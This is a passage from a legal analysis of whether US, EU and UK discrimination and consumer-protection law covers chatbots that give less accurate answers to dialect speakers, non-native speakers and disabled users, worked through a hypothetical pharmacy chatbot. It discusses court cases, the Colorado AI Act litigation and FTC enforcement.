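Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. It covers most universities, hospitals and city governments, and would cover the pharmacy because it receives Medicaid payments. But private plaintiffs must again prove intent. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), Martha Sandoval challenged Alabama's policy of giving its driving test only in English. At the time, Justice Department rules prohibited recipients of federal money from using methods that had discriminatory effects, even unintended ones. The Supreme Court held that individuals could not sue to enforce such rules, which left enforcement to the agencies that provide the money.

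In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order directed agencies to give such cases low priority and the attorney general to start repealing the Title VI rules on discriminatory effects. The Justice Department repealed its own rules in December 2025. Other agencies issue separate Title VI rules, so a hospital and a university may face different wording and would need to check the current text.

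Like the Justice Department's opinion on employment law, the order changes no statute and ends no private claims. But private parties have been unable to bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI since *Sandoval*. When a federal agency also stops enforcing disparate-impact rules, an unintended quality gap has almost no legal consequence under that statute.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to federally funded health programmes and adds sex, age and disability to the characteristics in Title VI. For race, courts have generally required private plaintiffs to prove intent, as under Title VI, but disability claims can succeed without proof of intent. In *Doe v. CVS Pharmacy* (2020), a federal appeals court let patients with HIV go ahead with a claim that their drug plan denied them meaningful access to their benefits by making them collect medicines at CVS or receive them by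 post.

In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under section 1557 that came closer to a monitoring duty than the other federal statutes discussed here. It prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", meaning any tool a health provider uses to support clinical decisions. Providers have an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify which tools use input variables that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. Both duties took effect in May 2025.

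This duty concerns what goes into a tool, not how well it works for different patients. A kidney-function formula with a term for race clearly falls under it. A language model has no field for race, so the pharmacy could argue that it has nothing to identify, even though a message in dialect may reveal the writer's race. The pharmacy could also dispute whether the chatbot supports clinical decisions. A chatbot that pharmacists consult before changing a dose does, but one that gives opening hours does not, and one that advises customers about combining medicines is a less clear case.

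The same rule requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source is complex or technical. A translated leaflet about a blood thinner would need such a review. It's less clear how the requirement applies to a chatbot that composes its answers directly in Spanish, because there may be no English source and no time for a translator to check each answer. Even if it applies, the pharmacy would have to review individual texts but not compare the quality of answers between groups.

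Both requirements come from a regulation, which the department can amend without Congress. The administration is hostile to disparate-impact rules, so a pharmacy should confirm the regulation's current wording before relying on either requirement.

### When poor English stands for national origin

Published tests have found that language models give worse answers to people with less education and to non-native English speakers. None of the federal statutes protects people simply because they have little education or weak English. A company could therefore deliberately give less educated customers worse service without breaking any of these laws, unless education was a cover for race or another protected characteristic.

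Language has a closer link to national origin, and courts have sometimes accepted it. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court found that San Francisco's schools had violated Title VI by giving no extra help with English to about 1,800 students of Chinese ancestry who did not speak it. But in *Garcia v. Gloor* (1980), a federal appeals court allowed a lumber shop to dismiss a bilingual salesman for speaking Spanish at work, because he could have followed its English-only rule. The link is therefore stronger for people who cannot switch to English. However, *Lau* relied partly on the kind of rule about discriminatory effects that *Sandoval* later weakened. In March 2025, the president also revoked an executive order that told agencies and recipients of federal money to help people with limited English.

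Whether a gap follows fluency or national origin also matters. When a chatbot does worse with clumsy English regardless of whether the writer comes from Mexico, Poland or Ohio, the gap follows fluency. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that one model gave worse answers to Iranian users than to Americans whose English was just as good, a gap that follows national origin much more directly.

### California and New Jersey

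State laws can protect more groups and cover more businesses. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to "all business establishments of every kind whatsoever". Besides race, sex, religion, disability and national origin, it protects citizenship, immigration status and primary language. A business that deliberately treated Spanish speakers worse could therefore be liable even if it had no bias against any nationality. However, the Act does not require businesses to provide services in languages other than English unless another law does, so poor answers in Spanish do not in themselves violate it.

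Plaintiffs can recover at least $4,000 for each violation, which makes Unruh claims much more attractive than federal ADA claims. But the California Supreme Court decided in *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors* (1991) that the Act covers only intentional discrimination. The main exception is that a violation of the ADA also violates the Unruh Act. The customer with aphasia might therefore win damages in California, while the customer who wrote in dialect would probably lose.

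New Jersey's Law Against Discrimination gives her a better chance. In January 2025 the state's Division on Civil Rights explained in guidance that the law applies to decisions made with algorithms, covers disparate impact as well as disparate treatment, and can make a business liable for a tool that another company built. In December 2025 the Division adopted rules on how disparate-impact claims work, including claims against public accommodations. The state's Supreme Court had already held in *Dale v. Boy Scouts of America* (1999) that a "place" of public accommodation need not have a fixed location. The US Supreme Court reversed that judgment in 2000, but on the separate ground of freedom of association.

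Under New Jersey law, the customer could identify the chatbot as the practice and the 10-percentage-point gap as the disparity. The pharmacy would reply that the chatbot serves a legitimate purpose, such as answering questions at night. She could then point to a less discriminatory alternative, perhaps a different model or a rule that sends uncertain questions to a pharmacist. She would need evidence that Black customers received worse answers, not only that messages in dialect did. She would also have to persuade a court that a wrong answer counts as unequal service.

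### Colorado's duty and its repeal

Colorado went further than New Jersey and enacted an express duty to look for discrimination. Its Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 24-205, became law in May 2024. It applied to "high-risk" systems, which played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and deployers of these systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme, complete an annual impact assessment, review each system for discrimination at least once a year, and report any they found to the state's attorney general.

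The Act listed limited English proficiency as a protected characteristic, so it directly protected a group that federal law protects only through national origin. But it exempted chatbots that only answered questions and operated under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, unless they played a substantial part in one of the listed decisions. The pharmacy's chatbot might well have been exempt.

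Technology companies, business groups and some consumer advocates criticised the Act, and legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. President Trump singled out the Act in Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*). The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but it could not cancel those laws by itself.

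On 9 April 2026, xAI, which develops the Grok language model, sued to block the Colorado Act. The Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side on 24 April, the first time the federal government had joined a suit against a state AI law. Three days later, with the agreement of both sides, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, the governor signed it on 14 May, and the 2024 Act never took effect.

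The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the annual reviews. It covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person in a field such as employment, lending or health care. A business must notify the people affected before using such technology. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain the technology's role within 30 days, and the person may ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

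The new law does not cover ordinary chatbots. Its definition excludes technology that answers questions in natural language if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable-use policy forbids using its output to make them. The law also excludes routine customer-service triage. A chatbot that decided whether a customer could have an early refill would be a stronger candidate for coverage, but most pharmacies are subject to HIPAA, the federal health-privacy statute, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* notes that the law largely exempts organisations subject to HIPAA.

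Colorado also passed a Chatbot Safety Act in 2026. Its requirements, described in the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, include protections for minors, procedures for users at risk of suicide, and an annual report on how well such safeguards work. The annual reports cover safety, not whether some groups get worse answers.

Even the narrower decision-making law may go unenforced for some time. The judge's order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, also protects companies from enforcement of any replacement passed in the same legislative session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a request by xAI for a preliminary injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine calculated a filing deadline of 11 June for that request. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* puts the deadline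 28 days after the adoption of final rules, which matches the order's wording. The docket showed no such request by mid-November.

The attorney general was still working from an interim draft of the rules at a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026) objected in a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that the attorney general had only promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and that this promise would not bind the office later.

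### The constitutional arguments

The repeal left open whether a state may impose a duty like Colorado's. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the 2024 Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional disparate impact by race and sex. In its complaint, the department objected to the monitoring requirement, arguing that a company that must look for disparities and answer for them will adjust its system until they disappear, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". It also objected to an exemption for discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

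The argument has some basis in precedent. Justice Scalia warned in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that disparate-impact law and equal protection would eventually conflict. But measuring outcomes by race is different from treating people differently by race. In *Parents Involved in Community Schools v. Seattle* (2007), Justice Kennedy wrote separately that schools could track enrolment and performance by race, because doing so did not subject any student to different treatment. The pharmacy could similarly close its gap by teaching the chatbot to understand more varieties of English. No customer would lose anything, and the company would not have to sort customers by race. The department's argument would be much stronger against a chatbot that guessed each customer's race and changed its answers to match. The diversity exemption is harder to defend, but a legislature could remove it and keep the duty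 to monitor.

xAI also relied on free speech. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, the company called developing a model an "expressive act" and argued that the Act would make it change its training data and instructions to suit the state's views. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists further claims that the law was too vague and burdened interstate commerce.

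The usual reply to a free-speech objection is that anti-discrimination law regulates conduct and may incidentally affect speech. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court gave the example of a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". But in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court held that Colorado could not use its public-accommodations law to make a designer create wedding websites with messages she rejected. A chatbot that discusses politics somewhat resembles the designer, but a pharmacy chatbot answering a question about ibuprofen does not. It is hard to see what message the company would express by giving some customers wrong answers more often than others.

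The Justice Department's claim that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results" is a weak objection to a duty to find differences in accuracy. A company that improves the worse answers produces fewer false results. It would produce more only if it closed the gap by degrading the answers other customers receive.

The court has not ruled on any of this. The privacy group EPIC suggests in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the repeal may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot, while McDermott expects both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law too.

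### Developer or deployer

If the customer had a claim, she would normally bring it against the pharmacy, which chose the chatbot and offered it to the public. The suit against Workday over its hiring tool went ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. That theory depends on employment statutes that cover an employer's agents, so it doesn't automatically apply to a shop's chatbot.

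Colorado's new law divides responsibility more explicitly. It has no anti-discrimination duty of its own, but DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that developers and deployers can both be liable under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws when covered technology influences a decision. Courts must divide liability by relative fault, and neither company has to pay the other's share. A contract can't shift that liability to the other party. Holland & Knight (2026) adds that developers are not liable when a deployer uses a system for an unintended purpose.

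The documents the developer and deployer exchange will therefore matter in a dispute. Developers must tell deployers about a system's known limitations and, where applicable, how to monitor it. A deployer would bear more of the fault if it had ignored a warning about poor performance in some dialects, and the developer would bear more if it was found to have concealed the problem. But developers must disclose only the limitations they know about, so one that never tests for quality gaps will have none to report.

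### Which laws require monitoring

Of the general laws discussed here, only Colorado's repealed Act required businesses to check the results of their systems for discrimination.

| Law | Does an unintended gap count? | Who can enforce it | Duty to look for gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title II, Civil Rights Act | Unsettled | Individuals, without damages; Justice Department | None |
| ADA, Title III | Yes, if the business fails to make a required adjustment | Individuals, without damages; Justice Department | None |
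| Section 1981 | No | Individuals | None |
| Title VI, Civil Rights Act | Not in private suits | Individuals; funding agencies | None |
| Section 1557, Affordable Care Act | Sometimes for disability; generally not for race in private suits | Individuals; Department of Health and Human Services | Identify clinical tools with protected characteristics as inputs (2024 rule) |
| Unruh Act, California | Mainly where it also violates the ADA | Individuals; public prosecutors | None |
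| Law Against Discrimination, New Jersey | Yes | Individuals; the state | None |
| Colorado's 2024 Act | Yes | Attorney general | Annual review and impact assessment; never took effect |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Left to existing state law | Attorney general | None |

Narrower rules require testing in particular fields. New York City's Local Law 144, for instance, requires employers to commission an independent bias audit every year if they use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. The law does not apply to customer service.

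Other rules encourage testing without requiring it. California's employment regulations of October 2025 make the quality and recency of a company's anti-bias testing, and its response to the results, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. The state's new privacy rules on automated decisions, which also begin on 1 January 2027, generally let people opt out of such decisions. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes an exception for some hiring and admissions tools that work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate. A business could hardly rely on that exception without testing its tool. Colorado's privacy rules require companies that use profiling for certain important decisions to disclose whether they have evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias. A company could comply by disclosing that it has not, but few would want to publish that.

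Companies have the strongest practical reason to monitor where they can be liable for unintended effects, as in New Jersey, because they need their own figures to dispute a claim or to show that no better alternative existed. Laws that require intent give them much less reason to monitor and may even discourage it, since a plaintiff trying to prove intent could use a report showing that the company knew about a gap and left it alone.

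## Whether European and British equality law covers a worse answer

Under European and British equality law, a gap in service quality that follows ethnic origin can be unlawful even if nobody intended it or knew about it. A customer does not have to prove that the company meant to discriminate, but evidence of the gap is harder to get because most of it is in the company's records. Private companies have no general duty to monitor for such gaps, but public bodies in Britain have a similar duty.

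### Which services and which groups

The race directive, which the Council of the European Union adopted in 2000, applies to employment, healthcare, social protection, education, and goods and services available to the public, including housing. It covers most chatbots that a shop, hospital or landlord opens to the public. It does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) bans sex discrimination in services offered to the public. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Equal treatment between women and men*, the ban does not cover the content of media or advertising. It also excludes education, so it would not apply to a school's tutoring chatbot that explained algebra worse to girls. The race directive would apply if the chatbot explained algebra worse to Roma pupils.

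EU law bans discrimination by religion, disability, age or sexual orientation in employment, but has no general ban covering services. In 2008 the European Commission proposed to close this gap, but the proposal needs the agreement of every member state and has never had it. Some national laws partly fill the gap. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act covers all four characteristics in standardised transactions with large numbers of customers. The Dutch Equal Treatment Act covers nationality, and Belgium and Finland ban discrimination by language.

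Few of these laws protect people with little education, who got worse answers in some of the published tests. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) examines such gaps in the protection against algorithmic decisions. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, received thirteen reports of discrimination by level of education between 2021 and 2024, but had no power to rule on that ground. One report concerned an insurer that aimed its communications at highly educated people.

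Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers more groups in a single statute. (Northern Ireland has separate laws.) In services, it prohibits discrimination based on race, sex, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and, for adults, age. Race includes nationality and national origin.

### Whether a worse answer is a worse service

A company might object that equality law covers access to a service but not its content. On this view, a chatbot that replies to everyone treats everyone equally, even if some replies are wrong.

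The objection that equality law does not cover a worse answer is weak in Britain. Section 29 of the Equality Act forbids a business to discriminate by not providing a service, and section 31 defines this to include not providing a service of the quality the business usually offers. The EU directives have no such wording, but the EU's Court of Justice has read the race directive broadly. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company hung its meters six to seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, but at about eye level elsewhere. The residents still got electricity, but they could not read their meters. The Court applied the directive and rejected a Bulgarian rule that a claimant must have lost a right or legitimate interest.

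The Dutch institute took a similar view of software in 2023. Breeze, a dating app, suspected that its algorithm showed non-white users' profiles less often and asked whether it could correct this. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2024), in *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps*, explain that anyone could join the app, so nobody had been refused access in the ordinary sense. But the institute reasoned that an app that works sufficiently worse for non-white people gives them lesser access. It found indirect discrimination and told Breeze that it was required, not just allowed, to prevent it. Correcting the disadvantage did not count as favouring non-white users.

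A worse chatbot answer fits this reasoning well, but the decision is weaker authority than it looks. The institute's decisions are advisory, and Breeze itself requested this one. Breeze offered no justification, and the institute accepted Breeze's assumptions about users' preferences without measurements.

### From a quality gap to indirect discrimination

Suppose the pharmacy chain from the previous section opens in Germany. Its chatbot is right 95 percent of the time when customers write standard German and 85 percent of the time when they write German strongly influenced by Turkish.

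A customer of Turkish origin would first identify a neutral practice. This could be the pharmacy's use of the chatbot as a whole, or something narrower, such as its decision to let the chatbot answer questions about drug interactions without a pharmacist. The narrower choice makes the later steps easier because it points to a specific alternative.

She would then show a particular disadvantage. The Court held in *CHEZ* that this disadvantage need not be serious, which again helps her. The practice need only disadvantage people of a given ethnic origin in particular.

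The size of the gap depends on which customers are compared. The natural pool is everyone who uses the chatbot, divided into customers of Turkish origin and others. If only one in five customers of Turkish origin writes in the affected way, the group gets correct answers 93 percent of the time overall, and the 10-point gap between ways of writing becomes a 2-point gap between ethnic groups. The customer would prefer to start from the people who get worse answers because of how they write, nearly all of whom may be of Turkish origin. *CHEZ* gives some support to that approach, but no ruling settles the point for a chatbot.

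The law also sets no fixed threshold for the size of the gap. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court considered a British rule that protected employees against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women met the requirement. The Court thought that this difference did not appear large enough by itself, but added that a smaller disparity might suffice if it persisted over a long period. The women's rate was 89 percent of the men's, which is about the same ratio as 85 percent accuracy to 95 percent. But if a court compared wrong answers instead, the affected group's rate would be three times as high, at 15 percent against 5. *Seymour-Smith* also predates the race directive's "would put" wording, which is easier to satisfy.

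Once the customer has shown a disadvantage, the pharmacy must justify its practice. Giving advice at night is a legitimate aim, but saving money is generally not enough by itself. The chatbot must be an appropriate and necessary way to achieve that aim. In *CHEZ*, the company wanted to prevent tampering with its meters, and the Court told the Bulgarian judges to ask whether a less restrictive measure would have worked and, if not, whether the harm to residents was out of proportion to the benefit. The alternatives that the customer could raise in New Jersey, a different model or a referral to a pharmacist, would therefore count against the pharmacy here too.

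If the chatbot gives worse answers to people with Turkish names, the analysis is different because this could be direct discrimination, which a service provider cannot justify when it is based on ethnic origin. The Dutch institute found no direct discrimination by Breeze because the algorithm had no access to ethnicity or photographs, but a chatbot processes whatever name the customer types. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* that direct discrimination by software is more common than lawyers have assumed. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on direct or indirect discrimination by a language model.

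### The dispute over generative systems

Scholars disagree about how well this body of law applies to systems that produce text. In *Generative Discrimination*, Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2024) think its wording is general enough to cover them. A chatbot open to the public is typically a service, although a model that one law firm uses to draft individually negotiated contracts might not be. They suggest that a court could treat the whole system as the neutral practice. They compare this to a nightclub's use of bouncers, which is neutral in general even if some bouncers turn people away because of race.

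Hacker and colleagues doubt that some harmful outputs cause a disadvantage the law covers. If a shop's chatbot remarks that gay people should not be hired, this is unlikely to count as employment discrimination because the remark has no link to an actual employer's recruitment. Pictures of chief executives that show only white men may shape attitudes, but it is hard to connect them to anyone losing a job. The researchers propose mandatory testing and audits, among other reforms, to address such harms.

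Hacker and colleagues do not include unequal accuracy in their list of hard cases, and it seems easier than most of them, because the customer asked for a service and received a worse version of it. The nearest example they discuss is Google's photo software, which labelled Black people as gorillas. They describe this as a deficient service but would rather treat it as harassment, which requires both a violation of dignity and a hostile or degrading environment. An ordinary wrong answer meets neither requirement, though a patronising refusal might count as harassment if it related to ethnic origin. They would have courts presume that a chatbot makes similar remarks to other users unless the company proves otherwise.

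Abiri and Towfigh are more pessimistic. Discrimination law compares a practice with a neutral baseline, and they argue that generative AI has none, because it presents the majority's culture as normal. This is a serious problem for a complaint about a chatbot's account of a minority's history, but a much smaller one for a complaint about its answer to a question on ibuprofen, where the correct answer is the same for everybody and the answers given to other customers supply the baseline.

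Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) point out in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that European courts judge discrimination case by case, and that the law deliberately has no uniform test that a programmer could build into a system. A European company therefore has no equivalent of the American 80 percent rule of thumb. It can measure the gap in its service quality precisely and still not know whether a court would find the gap too large.

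### Language and dialect as signs of ethnic origin

Neither directive lists language as a protected characteristic, so a claimant has to connect it with ethnic origin. In *CHEZ*, the Court included a common language among the markers of an ethnic group, along with shared religion, nationality and cultural background. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017) it held that one marker is not enough. A Danish lender had asked a customer born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity because he was born outside the EU and a few associated countries. The Court found no discrimination, because country of birth does not by itself determine ethnic origin and the rule affected everyone born outside those countries, whatever their ethnic group.

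A chatbot that does worse with all non-native German resembles the Danish lender's rule, because the people affected have little in common except that German is not their first language. The customer has a much stronger case if the chatbot does worse with a variety of German used mainly by people of Turkish origin. In a similar example from Hacker and colleagues, an employer who demands flawless German for a job that does not need it probably discriminates indirectly if the demand mainly harms people of a certain ethnicity.

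The law does not generally oblige a shop to offer its chatbot in Turkish. If the shop does offer Turkish and the chatbot's Turkish answers are worse than its German ones, Turkish-speaking customers could argue that they receive an inferior version of the same service.

British law also lets claimants rely on national origin. In *BBC Scotland v Souster* (2000), a Scottish court accepted that the Scots and the English can be separate groups for this purpose. A chatbot that often misunderstood Scots might therefore disadvantage people by national origin. Someone who writes in the dialect of Newcastle or Liverpool could not make this argument.

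### Proving a gap from outside

The burden of proof shifts to the company only once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination. Most users could not do this, because they cannot see what the chatbot told other people.

In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to know who had been hired or on what criteria, but that a judge could count the company's refusal to give any access to that information among the facts suggesting discrimination. The applicant, Galina Meister, was a Russian-born software engineer whom a German company had rejected twice for the same type of job without an interview. A pharmacy that refused to disclose any accuracy figures would run the same risk as that company.

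An older equal-pay case, *Danfoss* (1989), goes further. The employer's pay system was so opaque that staff could not tell how it set their wages, and men earned 6.85 percent more than women on average. The Court held that an average difference across a relatively large number of employees was enough to make the employer prove that its system did not discriminate. Chatbots are at least as opaque, so the same reasoning could apply to them, although a court would have to extend it beyond pay. It would also help only claimants who could show an average difference. A single customer would have too few answers to do that, but a campaign group could send a chatbot several thousand test questions.

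Published research can sometimes supply evidence that a claimant lacks. A student at the Free University in Amsterdam complained that exam software had failed to detect her face, probably because of her dark skin. She relied on her own experience and on studies showing that face detection works less well on darker skin. Privacy International's *Free University must prove anti-cheating software did not discriminate* reports that in 2022 the Dutch institute found this evidence sufficient for a presumption of discrimination and gave the university ten weeks to rebut it. The university later did so, which depended on having kept log-in records that it could analyse, although the institute criticised how it had handled her complaint. A chatbot user could also combine personal experience with published studies, but most published tests concern other models, languages or tasks.

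### What equality bodies can do

Every EU country has a public equality body that assists victims of discrimination. *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1499* (2024) sets minimum standards for these bodies' powers, including powers to obtain evidence. An equality body must be able to open an inquiry on its own initiative or after a complaint. National law must give it effective access to the information and documents needed to establish whether discrimination occurred, although a country may assign the inquiry to another authority. The body can then issue an opinion or a binding decision, depending on national law, and take part in court cases.

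According to the preamble, these powers should help establish the facts that shift the burden of proof. It also calls for staff and technology capable of assessing AI systems. Equality bodies may recommend which data companies should collect, so one could advise a bank to record how well its chatbot serves different groups, though the bank would not have to comply. The directive does not widen the underlying bans, so it adds nothing for a customer whose complaint concerns religion or age. A companion law, Directive 2024/1500, covers sex discrimination in employment and self-employment, so it has little bearing on customer service.

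Member states had until 19 June 2026 to adopt the new standards, and in July the European Commission opened infringement proceedings against 22 of the 27. *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives* lists every member state except Bulgaria, Italy, Latvia, Slovenia and Sweden. The proceedings are for failing to notify the Commission of full adoption, so a listed country may already give its equality body many of the required powers.

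Two of the listed countries have used existing powers against an algorithm. In February 2025 the Dutch institute found that Facebook mainly showed adverts for "typically female professions" to women. In the institute's view, Meta, Facebook's owner, should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm to prevent this, Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. France's Defender of Rights made a similar finding in October 2025 and gave Meta three months to report on its remedies, according to LexisNexis. Meta disagreed with the French decision.

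Under the Dutch reasoning, avoiding discrimination includes monitoring for it. If courts adopted this view, a ban on discrimination would come much closer to being a duty to look for it. So far the reasoning comes from an advisory body in a case about job adverts, where the lost opportunity was easier to see than in a chatbot's answer.

### Claims under the Equality Act

In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court made indirect discrimination easier to prove by holding that claimants need not explain why a practice puts their group at a disadvantage. The civil servants in that case had to pass a skills assessment before promotion, and candidates from ethnic minorities passed at about 40 percent of the rate of white candidates, for reasons nobody could explain. The claimants still had to show that the assessment caused the disadvantage and that they had suffered it themselves. Under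 the same rule, a customer given a wrong answer by a chatbot would not have to show what inside the model produced it. Lady Hale also advised employers, without requiring it, to monitor how their practices affect different groups and to look for ways to remove any disparity.

Since 2024, section 19A of the Act has also let people outside a disadvantaged group claim if a practice puts them at substantively the same disadvantage as the group. This follows *CHEZ*, in which the complainant ran a shop in the Roma district but was not Roma. A white customer who writes in a Caribbean variety of English could therefore claim if the chatbot gives worse answers to Black customers who write the same way.

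Claimants still have difficulty getting evidence. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021) that claimants must first prove facts from which a court could find discrimination, and that judges need not draw a conclusion against an employer that fails to call witnesses. Parliament abolished a statutory questionnaire procedure for claimants in 2014. If indirect discrimination was unintentional, a court must consider other remedies before it awards damages.

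Disabled customers have a stronger position. A service provider has to make reasonable adjustments when its practices put disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, which the Act defines as more than minor or trivial. The duty is anticipatory, so the provider owes it to disabled people in general and cannot wait for one of them to complain. A pharmacy should therefore consider in advance how its chatbot will handle short, broken sentences from someone with aphasia, and perhaps offer an easy route to a human. Under the official code of practice, providers should regularly review their adjustments, which is hard to do without checking how the chatbot performs for disabled users. However, a provider that never checks is liable only if a disabled person suffers from the missing adjustment.

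### The public sector equality duty

Section 149 of the Equality Act requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. It also binds private organisations when they carry out public functions. A council that runs a housing chatbot has to consider, before launch and during use, how the chatbot affects people with different protected characteristics.

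The Court of Appeal applied the public sector equality duty to software in *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020). The police had used live facial recognition to scan crowds in Cardiff. There was no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the police had never tried to find out whether it was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable, but held that it did not excuse the police from their own duty. They should have satisfied themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable bias.

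The duty applied in *Bridges* comes closer to a monitoring duty than anything else in general European or British equality law, because the police lost for failing to check for bias, whether or not there was any. After *Bridges*, a council could hardly buy a chatbot without asking the supplier for accuracy figures by group, or running its own test if the supplier had none. It would also need a lawful way to handle data on ethnicity, a problem that Article 4a of the EU AI Act addresses for organisations under EU law.

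The duty still does not require regular measurement. It sets no metric or timetable, and an authority may tolerate a gap it has properly considered, provided that the gap is not itself unlawful discrimination. Under the supporting regulations, public bodies in England must publish equality information every year, while those in Wales must also make arrangements to monitor how their policies and practices affect their ability to meet the duty. Individuals can enforce section 149 only through judicial review, a court procedure for challenging public decisions, and cannot claim damages for a breach. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality body, can assess an authority's compliance and issue a notice requiring it to comply.

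An ordinary shop or private pharmacy has no such duty when it serves its own customers, though the Consumer Duty separately requires financial firms to monitor outcomes.

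## What consumer protection law requires

Consumer protection law applies to anyone whom a business misleads or harms. It can therefore cover people with little education or weak English, whom most discrimination statutes leave out because they protect only listed characteristics. Like discrimination law, it mostly punishes bad results and seldom requires companies to look for them. The main exception is Britain's Consumer Duty, which applies to financial firms.

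The central American statute is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC enforces it, and individuals cannot sue under it. Deception concerns what a company leads people to believe about its product, while unfairness concerns the harm a practice does, even if the company made no claims.

### False claims of accuracy

A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains. The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone. A company also needs evidence for a factual claim before making it.

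In December 2024 the FTC applied these rules to IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software for home security systems. IntelliVision had advertised that its software had "zero gender or racial bias" and was trained on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the company lacked adequate evidence for the bias claim, and the training claim was false because the training images showed only about 100,000 people.

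IntelliVision's software had rates of false matches and missed matches that differed substantially by sex and race. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024), then one of five commissioners, did not accept that unequal error rates always amount to bias, a word with no agreed meaning. But he reasoned that because IntelliVision had not defined the word, it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation of its claim, including equal error rates.

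The FTC finalized its order against IntelliVision in January 2025. For 20 years, the company may not describe its face recognition as accurate or unbiased without competent and reliable testing. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025) adds that the company must record the methods and results of its tests, and how many images and people they included.

A company therefore has to test for equal performance if it advertises it, but not if it says nothing about the subject. Advertising an average is a harder case. Suppose one in ten customers of the pharmacy from the earlier sections writes in African American English. If accuracy is 85 percent for them and 95 percent for everyone else, the pharmacy could truthfully advertise 94 percent. But a customer could reasonably think that the figure applied to her own questions. By Ferguson's reasoning, the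 pharmacy would need evidence for that interpretation too, but its own figures show only 85 percent accuracy for some customers.

### Unfairness when customers cannot see the gap

A practice is unfair under section 5 if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC has to prove each element.

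Illness and lost money count as substantial injury. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to a large number of people can also count, but hurt feelings ordinarily do not. Wrong advice about combining medicines would easily qualify, and the FTC could act before anyone fell ill. The shopper who asked Rufus about a jacket and got links to other jackets lost perhaps a minute, so the FTC would need evidence that this happened to very many people or led them to waste money.

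A quality gap fits the second element well, because customers cannot avoid a problem they cannot see. The Consumer Federation of America (2024) made a similar point about car buyers, arguing that thousands would never have known how dealers had treated them without the FTC's cases. The pharmacy might reply that its chatbot shows everyone a warning to check important answers with a pharmacist, which is a reasonable defence if the warning is prominent and a pharmacist is easy to reach. But a customer who writes in dialect would not learn from a general warning that she is three times as likely as others to get a wrong answer.

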